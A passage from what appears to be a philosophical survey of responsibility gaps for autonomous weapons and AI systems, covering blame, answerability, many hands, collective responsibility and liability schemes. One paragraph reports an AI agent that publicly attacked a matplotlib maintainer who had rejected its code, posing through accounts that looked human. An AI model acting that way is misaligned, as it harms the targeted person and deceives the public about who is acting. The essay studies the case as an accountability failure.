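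The case for punishing robots has two problems. First, the essay concedes that engineers could design a robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Punishment* would then not help the robot reform, and destroying the robot would prevent it from reforming. Second, someone can think offenders deserve to suffer without being a sadist. A judge may hate passing a sentence but think justice requires it. The idea that a robot could acknowledge fault is more promising, because the families of the dead may want that. But a report that the aircraft has revised its representation of a white flag is not an admission of guilt unless the aircraft understands what it did to them.

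### Child soldiers and Joseph Kony

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that something can be too independent for its commander to be responsible for its actions, yet not be responsible itself. Children make their own decisions, so the officers who send them into battle do not control them. But they do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. The officers would lack control even if the children were reliable. A child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child could still decide to kill someone else. Sparrow says that no one controlled the armies of children that fought in Angola and Liberia, and that no one was responsible for the civilians they killed.

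Sparrow expects robots to remain between tools and full moral agents for the foreseeable future. We tend to deny that anything falls between the two, and treat whatever does as either a tool or a responsible adult.

Simpson and Müller agree that such cases occur. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, in England. Simpson and Müller think that no one was fully morally responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But they deny that the same is true of killings by child soldiers. Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in and around northern Uganda and forced them to fight. Simpson and Müller hold Kony and the adult lieutenants who helped him responsible for the deaths of the people those children killed, because the adults armed the children, put them under extreme psychological pressure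 and led them into attacks that would probably involve unjust killings.

Kony might be responsible only because he wanted those killings. Simpson and Müller reply that negligence would be enough. It is negligent to give someone a dangerous tool that they are not competent to use, even for a permissible task. Someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone is responsible if she crashes, even though she can very nearly drive. In the same way, people who send out a nearly competent robot are responsible for its unjust killings.

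This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim about child armies, but it works only while the robot is not yet competent. Once the learner has passed her test, it is not negligent to give her the keys, and if she deliberately drives into a crowd, she is to blame. If a robot passes an equally demanding test, sending it into battle may not be negligent either, in which case the people who sent it are not to blame for what it does. But the robot is also not to blame, because passing the test does not make it a moral agent.

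Simpson and Müller allow for something similar, which they call a "blameworthiness" gap, when a well-built system fails in conditions it was not required to withstand. The Gradient objects that this way of thinking suits bridges better than sophisticated robots. Suppose we train a battalion so well that it endangers civilians less than any earlier battalion did, and one of its soldiers commits a war crime. We would still want to know whether that soldier deserved punishment, and the battalion's good record would not answer that question.

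### Too many people to answer

When Kiener says that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, he means answerability. He argues that people can be answerable without being at fault if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents, so the driver must answer to the parents even though he did nothing wrong. He might say only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, but it would be callous to tell them that it had nothing to do with him.

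This draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to do what it favours. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but don't take them, you have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, and Kiener thinks the next best thing he can do is answer for it. Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement.

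When the lorry drives itself, many people meet both requirements. Kiener imagines that Carol's software speeds a vehicle up when its sensors detect a gap in the fog, and that Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The vehicle accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither Carol nor Dan was at fault, but both must answer for the crash, and so must any testers and regulators who contributed to it. The practical problem is that we cannot call all of them to account, and it would be unjust to pick out a few arbitrarily.

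Someone could object that there is still nobody to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed, since no one thinks there is such a gap in the movements of the planets. He doubts that we also need blame once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault.

This is plausible for the lorry, because a careful human driver would also have been blameless, but less plausible for Sparrow's aircraft. The officer and the engineers can all tell the families that they did their best. But if a pilot had bombed the soldiers, the families would have been entitled to see him tried, and it is hard to see why replacing him with a machine should entitle them to less. If Kiener's kind of answerability were enough, the Accountability Condition would also rule out almost nothing.

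### Harms with nobody to blame

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Herman Veluwenkamp proposes to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. The first, an epistemic responsibility gap, is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. Investigators face one if the maker and the army accuse each other after an attack by an autonomous aircraft, and fire has destroyed the aircraft's records. Better records would help to close this gap. The second, control misalignment, occurs when the right people lack control. This happens if the officer who can see the battlefield cannot recall the aircraft, but a technician who knows nothing about the battle can. The army should correct this whether or not the aircraft has harmed anyone.

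*The risks of autonomous machines* also moves the discussion from blame to control. It argues that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or similar parties. It identifies the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep its risks morally acceptable.

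These proposals would help engineers and armies decide what to fix. But an army could keep perfect records, give control to the right people, use only machines with acceptable risks, and still have one of those machines do something terrible. Calling that harm blameless would be correct, but it wouldn't answer Sparrow's objection, which is that nobody is to blame.

A machine's autonomy explains why nobody is to blame for a harm only when the machine takes a person's place and does something for which that person would have had no excuse, although everyone who built, tested and launched it took due care. If someone built, sold or launched the machine carelessly, that person is to blame for at least part of the harm, however autonomous the machine was. Someone is also to blame when a culprit exists but nobody can identify them. Some failures of well-built machines are nobody's fault, but the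 same is true of bridges and medicines, so autonomy does not explain the absence of blame in those cases.

The bombing of the surrendering soldiers is a harm of this kind if the engineers and the officer were careful. So is the death of a prisoner if a well-tested guard robot recognises him as a prisoner and shoots him anyway. But if the robot mistakes a farmer's stick for a rifle in bad light, it makes a mistake that a careful human guard might also have made, and we would not have blamed the guard either.

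## Harms with many human and machine contributors

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time, but dozens of people may contribute to what a weapon does. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance. A contractor carelessly labelled some of the training images, believing they were for a parking app. An engineer set the firing threshold slightly too low, a tester skipped one low-light trial, and an officer extended the patrol area by a kilometre without checking for hospitals. If any one of them had done better, the drone would not have hit the ambulance. Each did something slightly wrong, but it seems too harsh to blame any of them fully for the deaths.

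This is the problem of many hands. Some contributors, like the tester, do too little to deserve full blame, and others, like the contractor, know too little about what they are contributing to.

### Many hands without a machine

The problem can arise without any AI. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of three factories that together kill some fish, although none of them is responsible if responsibility requires that one could have done otherwise. Suppose the waste from any two factories is enough to kill the fish, and all three discharge their waste at once. Each manager can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway. If the factories decide in turn, the last one can sometimes save the fish, and is responsible for killing them if it discharges its waste anyway, but other sequences of decisions still leave nobody responsible.

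Under this test, as Naumov and Tao (2025) state it in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, someone is responsible for an outcome only if she could at some point have prevented it whatever the others did. They prove that, when everyone can see the decisions already made, a procedure leaves someone responsible for every possible outcome if and only if, however events unfold, one person at some point could settle the matter either way by herself. In one example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes in secret. No committee member is ever responsible for the result, because none of them can guarantee a different one. The dean is always responsible, because he could have decided the question himself.

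Giving one person this power in order to avoid gaps may be a serious drawback. The test also fails to hold some people responsible when it should. Naumov and Tao discuss a missile that launches only if two officers turn their keys at the same moment. If one officer turns her key and the other refuses, the refusal plainly prevents the launch. But on their definition, neither officer is responsible for the failure to launch, because neither could have guaranteed a launch.

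Kiener discusses two assassins whose bullets hit a victim at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither assassin could have saved him by holding fire, but both are fully responsible for his death. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, Kiener distinguishes full responsibility from sole responsibility and denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. The same reasoning applies to the factories if their managers knew what the waste would do.

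Kiener thinks the tester in the ambulance case must answer for the whole accident, but even if she must, the problem remains. The assassins each intended to kill, whereas she only skipped a trial. That minor lapse does not deserve the blame we would give someone who knowingly risked the ambulance crew's lives, so the contributors may together deserve less blame than the deaths seem to call for.

### Whether the machine's gap is a case of many hands

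To tell this problem from a gap caused by a machine's autonomy, we can imagine that one person did everything the contributors did and knew everything they knew. In the ambulance case, that person would have labelled the images carelessly, lowered the threshold, skipped the trial and extended the patrol. She would have been reckless, and we would blame her for the deaths, so the blame is missing because the work was divided. In Sparrow's story, if the engineers and the officer were all careful, one person who did all their work would have been careful too. Nobody would be to blame for bombing the surrendering soldiers even then, so the division of labour does not explain the gap.

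Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap attributed to new AI systems reduces to either the problem of many hands or the problem of collective agency. An extended abstract, Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), describes three ways to think of an AI system:

- If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it through the idea of a responsible collective agent.
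- If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands.
- If it is not a moral agent at all, the gap also reduces to the problem of many hands.

On this view, AI adds to the older problems by giving people new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training. Its effects are also wider because there are so many systems in so many places.

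The argument is valuable as a warning, because most real systems have many makers and people may blame a machine's autonomy for a failure caused by many small human lapses. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, similarly complains that talk of a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions behind it.

However, the argument fails as a general reduction if a responsibility gap can arise with only one contributor. Suppose that a careful engineer designs, builds, tests and launches a rescue robot by herself, and it recognises an injured climber and pushes him off a ledge, killing him. If she had no reason to expect this, nobody is to blame, even though the work was not divided among several people. Counting the robot as a second contributor does not save the reduction, because the problem would then be that the robot killed the climber and cannot bear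 responsibility for it, which is the gap that the reduction was supposed to explain.

### What a group could answer for

When the work really was divided, one solution is to hold the contributors responsible together. Miller (2025) gives an account of collective responsibility that does not treat groups as agents. In his example, a soldier sees a man who seems to be planting a bomb. A drone sends close-up pictures to its crew, the analysts correctly conclude that he is planting one, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each does their part toward an end that they all share and that depends on the others sharing it. Miller holds that each is individually responsible for the man's death, jointly with the others. Who must answer for it under the army's own rules is a separate question, and it might be only the commander.

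Miller doubts that robots could take part in a joint action of this kind. If one robot did the analyst's job and another did the operator's, the second would fire only if the first had identified the man, but the first could identify him whether or not the second fired. Each would pursue the end that someone had programmed into it, and they would have no shared end.

This account suits the drone crew better than the people behind the destroyed ambulance. The contractor did not know the officer existed, so the two had no common end. Miller also extends joint responsibility to omissions. He would allow courts to hold a whole military unit criminally liable when many members each contributed a little to a terrible outcome, or merely failed to stop or report those who did. Commanders would usually face heavier punishment than their subordinates. Holding the unit liable is reasonable when soldiers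 serve together and can see what the others are doing, but a contractor who labels pictures in another country is not part of the unit.

List goes further than Miller and treats some groups as agents in their own right. One reason to do so is that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a three-member committee may approve a weapon only if it is accurate and its operators are well trained. Ann thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the weapon is accurate but the training is poor, and Cara thinks the reverse. The committee votes on each condition separately, finds a majority for both, and approves the weapon, although Ben and Cara both oppose this. List has written about such votes, which theorists call discursive dilemmas. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, the committee cannot claim to have opposed its use, even though most of its members can.

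A company or an army held accountable as a group can change its procedures, apologise and pay. But it cannot go to prison, and its members may feel no guilt if all the blame falls on the organisation. List's approach also works only for organisations that make decisions. The contractor, the engineer's firm and the army form a supply chain, and nobody makes decisions for the whole chain.

### The Accountability Horizon

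Contributions are even harder to separate when people and machines keep reacting to each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a theorem stating that, beyond a certain level of machine autonomy, nobody can divide responsibility acceptably among the members of such a team. They write ρᵢ(o) for member i's share of responsibility for a type of outcome o, and propose four axioms:

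- Attributability: only members who affected the outcome bear responsibility for it. If ρᵢ(o) > 0, then CEᵢ(o) > 0, where CEᵢ(o) measures how much i's action changed the probability of o.
- Foreseeability Bound: a member's share is no greater than the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome. So ρᵢ(o) ≤ κᵢ(o), where κᵢ(o) is the probability of o given i's action and what i knew at the time.
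- Non-Vacuity: at least one member has a significant share. For some i, ρᵢ(o) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed number greater than zero.
- Completeness: the shares add up to the whole. That is, Σᵢ ρᵢ(o) = 1.

The theorem applies to teams with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. Each AI agent gets one score between 0 and 1 for how much it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and another for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The product of the two scores is the agent's overall autonomy, and Λ is the lowest overall autonomy among the AI agents in the loop.

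Tibebu and Shemtaga first argue that some outcomes depend only on the n members of the loop, so by Attributability nobody else can bear responsibility for them. They then argue that no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the Foreseeability Bound, each member's share of responsibility is therefore at most 1 − Λ, and the shares total at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to total 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, so no division then satisfies the axioms. They call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

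In a loop of three, such as a trader and two trading programs, the horizon is 2/3. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, or 0.9 in total, so a tenth of it belongs to nobody. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, a doctor works in a loop with two AI programs and Λ is only 0.175, so the upper limit on the total is 2.475, well above 1. They chose these scores for illustration, and their tests on 3,000 simulated teams check only that the model behaves as the theorem predicts.

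A defender of accountability should reject the Foreseeability Bound. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills her. He could foresee her death with a probability of only 1/6, so the axiom limits his share to 1/6, while Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. No acceptable division exists, even though he is fully responsible and the case involves no machine autonomy. Foresight matters because people need some warning of what they may be doing, and a one-in-six chance of killing someone is ample warning. The example also undermines the claim that an acceptable division always exists below the horizon, because the proof assumes that the members' κ values add up to at least 1, and here they don't.

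The limit on what members can foresee is also doubtful. Someone who cannot predict each of a machine's decisions may still be nearly certain of the overall result. For example, an officer who orders thousands of attacks can be almost sure that at least one will hit the wrong people.

Completeness is hard to maintain if both assassins are fully responsible, because their shares then add up to 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom by noting that courts can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of a harm that cannot be divided, but this suggests that responsibility need not come in shares at all. The axiom is more plausible for compensation, since someone has to bear every pound of the loss. But the Foreseeability Bound does not fit compensation, because a careless driver may owe the full cost of a crash that was unlikely to happen.

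A defender of the Accountability Condition might object even to a team that satisfied all four axioms, because the model lets AI agents bear some of the responsibility. If all three members of the hospital loop had equal foresight, the paper's recommended method of division would assign two-thirds of the responsibility to software. The paper notes that the impossibility disappears if, as a believer in collective responsibility might say, only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome.

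### Why practitioners cannot say who is accountable

People who work with AI describe more ordinary obstacles. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 papers on unaccountable AI and interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 with a technical background, 7 with a legal background and 7 with a background in the social side of the technology. They identified 20 conditions that hinder accountability, then looked for them in a widely used AI agent.

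One engineer said that developers can trace a problem in ordinary software to, say, line 300 of a file, whereas AI systems are probabilistic and it is hard to identify who is responsible. A researcher wondered whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has spent six months learning from new data. Another engineer compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, because they too can say they only used someone else's component.

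Many people did not know what the rules required. Unclear or conflicting law came up in 38 passages of the interviews, more than any other condition. Another 20 passages concerned people who had no contact with the professional standards for their own work, a problem none of the 15 papers mentioned. These are counts of passages, not people, so they do not show how common each problem is. The interviews were also part of a broader project, and the interviewers did not set out to ask about every condition.

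In early 2026, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for the Python programming language. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. When a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used accounts that made it look human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

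Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. The number is less striking than it looks because some of the conditions, such as not being a legal person and being unable to learn from consequences, hold for any AI system today and even for simple tools like a hammer.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some of these conditions make accountability unachievable, however hard people try, unless the arrangement itself changes. They place the conditions on a scale. Organisations could solve the problems at one end now, for instance by naming the person responsible for each decision and tracking what the system does. The problems in the middle call for new laws or different commercial incentives, which the firms that benefit from the present arrangements may resist. The problem at the far end is that machines cannot suffer punishment or feel remorse. A machine therefore cannot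 be held accountable, but a person could still be accountable for it, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the law could make people liable regardless of fault. Somebody had set the OpenClaw agent running and could have stopped it, but the volunteer had no way to find out who that was.

### In principle or in practice

Whether the OpenClaw case meets the Accountability Condition depends on what "can be held accountable" means. If it means only that someone could fairly answer for the harm, even if no one can find them, the case meets the condition. The case of the destroyed ambulance does too, at least if several people's partial blame is enough. But under this reading, a government could meet the condition while dividing the work among so many contractors that no victim ever got an answer.

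If the condition requires accountability in practice, investigators must have a realistic chance of finding the people at fault and making them answer for the harm. The same drone might be permissible for an army that keeps good records and investigates its mistakes, but not for one that does neither. This seems right, because the first army's victims have a better chance of seeing someone held accountable. But the requirement would also count against many activities that involve no autonomous machines, such as running a ferry company whose failures nobody can trace to individuals. Nor can investigators be required to succeed every time, since even a good police force leaves some murders unsolved.

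Whether someone must be accountable in practice or only in principle depends on why accountability matters. Sparrow's argument from respect requires only that there be someone we could fairly hold responsible. The arguments from deterrence and redress require accountability in practice, because a culprit nobody can find has little reason to fear punishment and pays no compensation.

That reading also makes it easier to find someone at fault. Many of the obstacles practitioners describe, such as missing records and decisions with no named owner, result from choices. The officer who launched the drone may have contributed very little to the destruction of the ambulance, but if she knew that nobody would be able to trace the drone's mistakes, the families can still ask her why she launched it.

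## Accepting or assigning responsibility in advance

An army could settle who will answer for its autonomous weapons before deploying them. Someone might volunteer, or the law might appoint someone. If such an arrangement works, the Accountability Condition rules out very little, because any army willing to make the arrangement can meet the condition. The families of the surrendering soldiers might want four things from the arrangement: respect for the dead, deterrence of further attacks, punishment of someone who deserves it, and compensation.

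### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens propose that a president or general accept, before the fighting starts, the blame and punishment for whatever the army's autonomous robots do. They call this a "blank check" because she does not know what she will have to answer for, though it is clear that she is the one who will answer. They agree with Sparrow that we cannot fairly blame the programmer or the machine, or simply assign the blame to an officer. In their view, her informed and unforced consent makes the difference. They argue that people can connect two things merely by agreeing to, as English speakers did with the word "chair" and chairs, and that a general can connect herself in the same way to acts she did not cause. They admit that scapegoating also works this way, but a community picks its scapegoats arbitrarily and without asking them first.

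The general would accept this burden in exchange for the prestige of her office, much as a ship's captain takes the blame for her officers' conduct even if she has no clear causal link to it. She would also get the credit if the robots behaved well. Soldiers under her could state on record that they were deploying the robots unwillingly and accepted no responsibility. If someone forced her to sign, that person would arguably be responsible instead. If nobody was willing to sign, the army should not use the robots. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might halt the development of such weapons.

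The blank check does more for deterrence than the other three demands. A general who will go to prison if the robots massacre prisoners has a strong reason to test them thoroughly, and not to deploy them if the tests worry her. She has this reason whether or not she would deserve prison. One possible objection is that the army could punish one signatory after each massacre and find another. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people learn from disasters, so volunteers should become scarcer. That is plausible if officers expect to be punished. But an ambitious officer may expect nothing terrible to happen during her two years in the post, and may doubt that the government that wanted the robots would prosecute her. The threat of prison would also give her a reason to hide what the robots did.

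The blank check does little for compensation, since no general has enough money to compensate for the deaths of a column of soldiers. Sparrow holds that respect requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to take an enemy's life. The general has accepted responsibility for the result, but she has no such decision to defend, because no human decided to bomb these soldiers. She can tell the families why she launched the aircraft, but she could have done that without signing anything. By signing, she agrees only to stand trial, and it is doubtful that she would deserve to be convicted.

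### Whether a signature can make someone blameworthy

A patient can make it permissible for a surgeon to cut him open simply by communicating his consent. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, asks whether people have a similar power to make themselves responsible. He thinks the general's blank check faces a dilemma. If the robots do harm through no fault of hers, it is inappropriate to blame her even though she signed, and if she was at fault, she is to blame regardless of her signature.

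The argument assumes that blame requires fault. Kiener supports this by reviewing the main theories of blame, which treat it as a negative moral judgement, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in one's relationship with the person blamed. On each theory, we need to refer to a fault to distinguish blame from sadness or disappointment. Someone who declares that she deserves hatred does not thereby make it fitting to hate her, and he thinks the same is true of blame. It is also true of criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender for doing wrong.

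Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to their comparison with medical consent, which they think transfers some responsibility to the patient. But the patient gives up only his own right to complain if a known risk materialises. Perhaps the general likewise gives up her right to complain about being punished, but she still would not deserve the punishment. If an innocent man volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence, he may have no grievance against the judge who lets him, but the murder is still unpunished.

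The second half of the dilemma is less convincing, because accepting a role can change what counts as a fault. A lifeguard who reads a novel while a stranger drowns unnoticed is to blame because she had accepted a duty to watch the water, whereas a holidaymaker who does the same may have done nothing wrong. In the case of the drone that destroyed an ambulance, the contractor, the engineer, the tester and the officer each made a small mistake, and nobody had the job of checking the whole. If a general had accepted that job and neglected it, she would deserve more blame than any of them. Accepting responsibility in advance can therefore close gaps that come from dividing up the work, but it doesn't close the gap in Sparrow's story if everyone, including the general, did everything they had agreed to do.

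Kiener assumes that facts about fault come first and that blame has to fit them. Philosophers disagree about this order, and Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute over responsibility gaps to it. On one view, a person *is* responsible because of facts about her, such as what she controlled and knew, and we may *hold* her responsible only if those facts are true of her. On the other, which many philosophers find in Peter Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon attribute the first view to both Sparrow and Himmelreich, although the two disagree about whether gaps exist. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held the second view and believed in gaps.

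If people must be responsible before they can rightly be held responsible, the general's signature does not make him responsible, just as a false confession does not change who committed the crime. If being responsible instead depends on our practices of holding people responsible, the blank check could more plausibly make him so. A society might settle into blaming whoever signed, and there would be no independent fact about responsibility to make that practice mistaken. People may already be inclined this way, since the participants in Kneer and Christen's experiment held the general more responsible when he sent an AI system than when he sent a human pilot.

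The same participants also held the AI morally responsible, however, and Oimann and Tollon point out that philosophers who put practice first would have to seriously consider whether we should blame robots. Such philosophers usually avoid unwelcome results by adding that a response must be fitting, so toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people started blaming them. But if resentment is a response to someone's disregard for others, it does not fit a general who took every precaution. Putting practice first therefore rescues the blank check only if a society can also decide what is fitting. This is easier to believe about explanations and apologies than about resentment, because conventions often settle who must apologise on behalf of a ship or a company.

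### Taking answerability and taking a gamble

Kiener thinks people can take on answerability at will, but not blame or punishment. Suppose a hospital's AI system misdiagnoses a patient and nobody is at fault. The head of the department could tell the family that she will answer for it. They would then be entitled to explanations from her, and she could not refuse by pointing to the software. She can take on answerability before or after the harm. If she does so afterward, she may know what she is taking on, unlike someone who signs a blank check.

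This power has another use if, as Kiener has more recently argued, AI makes too many people answerable rather than too few. If a dozen people must answer for a crash and the victims cannot question them all, one of the dozen could volunteer to answer, which would spare the victims an arbitrary choice of whom to question.

Someone who volunteers to take responsibility after a disaster shows the victims some respect, because she treats their loss as something that calls for an answer. But volunteering does little to deter carelessness, because she was under no threat when she made her decisions, and careless people are probably the least likely to volunteer. She also accepts no punishment, and the victims get compensation only if she or her employer offers it.

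According to Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard would allow the use of autonomous weapons only if a human being accepts responsibility beforehand for actions of the weapon that could not be foreseen. They call this a "moral gambit". Whoever takes it hopes that nothing unforeseen will happen but accepts the blame if it does. Unlike the blank check, the gambit cannot come with a job. Each person must choose it freely, with a good technical understanding of the system and of where the army will use it.

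They also restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons, such as those that destroy equipment or incapacitate people without killing or permanently injuring them. With a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives, which they think is wrong even if she is willing to take the blame. This is a good objection to relying on volunteers, because the officer's consent to being blamed does not waive the victims' objection to the risk.

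It is hard to see why the objection should apply only to lethal weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose, so a system that an army sends to destroy parked trucks is non-lethal even though it may kill a driver asleep in his cab. The driver has not agreed to the gamble either. They answer that the army must reduce the risk of such deaths as far as possible, but a lethal weapon might be just as unlikely to kill the wrong person. They could reply that soldiers accept that the enemy may kill them on purpose, but not that they may die because an officer's gamble failed. Yet stray shells also kill soldiers nobody aimed at, and few people think that this alone makes artillery impermissible.

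The gambit also faces Kiener's dilemma. If the officer's gamble was reasonable, losing it does not make her blameworthy. If it was reckless, she was at fault when she took it, whether or not she had accepted responsibility.

### Duties that nobody volunteered for

Suppose a squadron of drones mistakes a mountain village for an insurgent compound and kills a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) argues that the developers have a moral duty to take responsibility for her death even though they are not to blame for it. Goetze rejects proposals that simply assign legal liability or impose a professional code, because they avoid the question of why the developers should answer for the harm. Goetze instead explains the duty through "moral entanglement", in which one agent can be responsible, in some sense, for what another does because of a special connection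 between them. On this account, developers of autonomous systems have such a connection to what the systems do.

If a child breaks a neighbour's window despite proper supervision, her parent ought to apologise and offer to pay, even though the parent did nothing wrong. It would be rather callous not to, although the same offer from a passer-by would be strange. An engineer who says that the girl's death has nothing to do with him because it was not his fault is making a similar mistake to a parent who refuses on those grounds.

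It is less clear who is entangled. The contractor who labelled images for what he thought was a parking app helped to build the drone that destroyed the ambulance. If contributing is enough, the duty falls on people who had no idea what they were contributing to. If entanglement also requires knowledge or influence, the army and the manufacturer are more entangled than most of the programmers. Either way, nobody deserves punishment on this view. The families may get acknowledgement from people whose work contributed to the girl's death, which is a form of respect, but individual programmers could rarely pay them adequate compensation. A duty that nobody enforces would also deter little.

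People might also be expected to answer for the harm a system causes because they benefit from using it. Eggert considers what she calls the Acceptance View, on which people who use self-driving cars or autonomous weapons commit themselves to putting right whatever harm these cause, somewhat as they might by signing a waiver. Benefit seems a plausible ground for this commitment, especially if the machine favours its user's interests over other people's.

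Eggert, though, questions whether the principle that beneficiaries should pay applies to the owner of a self-driving car. The principle usually applies when someone has benefited unjustly, or when we have to divide a cost among people who are not liable but who differ in how much they benefit. The expected benefit of a self-driving car may be fewer road deaths, which may be what justifies using it, and much of that benefit goes to other road users. Eggert leaves open whether anyone has a duty to accept responsibility in this way and whether others could enforce it.

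In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) would assign responsibility without requiring anyone to accept it. When no one seems to be responsible for a bad outcome, Gong would assign responsibility primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily exercised some earlier control that led to the situation being uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. A commuter who switches her car to self-driving mode so that she can answer her emails meets both conditions.

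Gong holds that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person. This seems too optimistic. The engineer who builds a rescue robot alone may do it purely to help injured climbers. An officer who launches an aircraft under orders may expect no personal benefit, and it is debatable whether she acts voluntarily. If the satisfaction of helping counted as a personal benefit, the second condition would exclude hardly anyone. Expecting to benefit is also not a fault, so it may be a good reason to make the commuter pay for an accident but not to punish her for it.

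### Strict liability and war torts

In civil law, strict liability usually means that someone must pay for a harm even if they were not at fault. The keeper of a tiger may have to compensate anyone it mauls, however good the cage was. Criminal law also has strict liability offences, such as polluting protected waters, which someone can commit without being at fault.

Kiener gives three reasons why criminal strict liability does not rescue the blank check. First, strict liability offences are normally minor ones that keep society running smoothly, whereas shooting people who are surrendering is a war crime. Second, most of these offences carry no serious stigma, but a conviction for killing innocent people would. Third, they normally place the burdens of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. A general uses the robots to protect her soldiers and serve her country, and she is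 unlikely to gain the most personally.

These reasons are much weaker as objections to making the state pay. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed doing this through a system of "war torts." A tort is a civil wrong, for which the usual remedy is money. War crimes generally require someone to have acted with intent or at least recklessly, so an autonomous weapon could cause what looks like a war crime even though no one has committed one. States already owe reparations when they break the laws of war, but they owe nothing for civilians they kill by accident in a lawful attack. Crootof would make them pay for civilian harm in both cases. War torts would exist alongside war crimes, as tort law and criminal law do within a country.

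War torts would compensate victims much better than a general's signature, provided that states agree to them and some court or commission can make states pay. They could also deter harm, because if the money comes out of the defence budget, even an army that already takes due care has a reason to buy more accurate weapons. A rich state, however, might treat the payments as a running cost and change nothing. Nobody would be punished unless someone had also committed a crime. Whether war torts showed respect would depend on whether the state also acknowledged what happened, by admitting that its weapon attacked the wrong people and providing the records to prove it. Without that admission, the family may see the money as the price of a life.

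An insurer can also pay, as some traffic laws already require. It can encourage caution by charging more for risky systems or refusing to cover a machine until its maker has tested it. But if premiums do not reflect the risk, the people it insures have less reason to take care. Nobody could sensibly punish the insurer for a death. A family also would not feel that the insurer had shown respect for their son by settling the claim, since its only connection to his death is a contract.

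### When a volunteer is a scapegoat

*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) uses two cases to show that filling a responsibility gap with the wrong person can make things worse. In the first, a shipping company gives a middle manager little to do but makes him fully responsible, in his job description, for every wreck. One of the ships sinks and its crew die. In the second, regulators will license a medical AI system only if its developers name someone to take responsibility for its errors. A lottery decides which team must choose that person, and the team votes for its least popular member, who mostly assisted the others.

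The manager can be a scapegoat even though he accepted his job. Da Silva also discusses a case from the philosophers Himmelreich and Lawford-Smith, in which a large company contaminates a water supply. The company offers an after-hours cleaner, who had nothing to do with the contamination, a generous payment to resign and make a large charitable donation on its behalf. Himmelreich and Lawford-Smith think this can be acceptable if the cleaner is free to refuse. Da Silva disagrees, and notes that the cleaner could not provide the apology that people might want. Even if the cleaner has no complaint, the public does, because the people who contaminated the water have still not answered for it.

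Unlike the cleaner, a general can order more tests or refuse to use the weapon. That power would make it reasonable to turn to her even if she had signed nothing. She deserves blame if she used that power badly, but if she used it well, sending her to prison makes her a scapegoat too, even though she volunteered and holds a high rank.

Making one person pay can also be unfair. Da Silva imagines a team of physicians who write a program that detects lung cancer early and saves many lives, but also wrongly tells some healthy people that they are ill. The government allows the program only if one member of the team accepts responsibility for all the harm. It is unjust for her to bear the whole cost of something that benefits so many, even though she helped to create the program and so is not a mere scapegoat. A fund or an insurance scheme could spread the cost.

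For Da Silva, to fill a gap is to do something that a fully responsible person would have had to do, such as apologise or pay, without being fully responsible oneself. Someone should fill a gap only if:

- there is a threat of more than trivial harm, unlike when software overcharges people a dollar for a film;
- the gap is unavoidable, or there are reasons to allow it;
- it is possible to address the harm;
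- addressing it serves one of the purposes of holding people responsible, and not just a desire for revenge;
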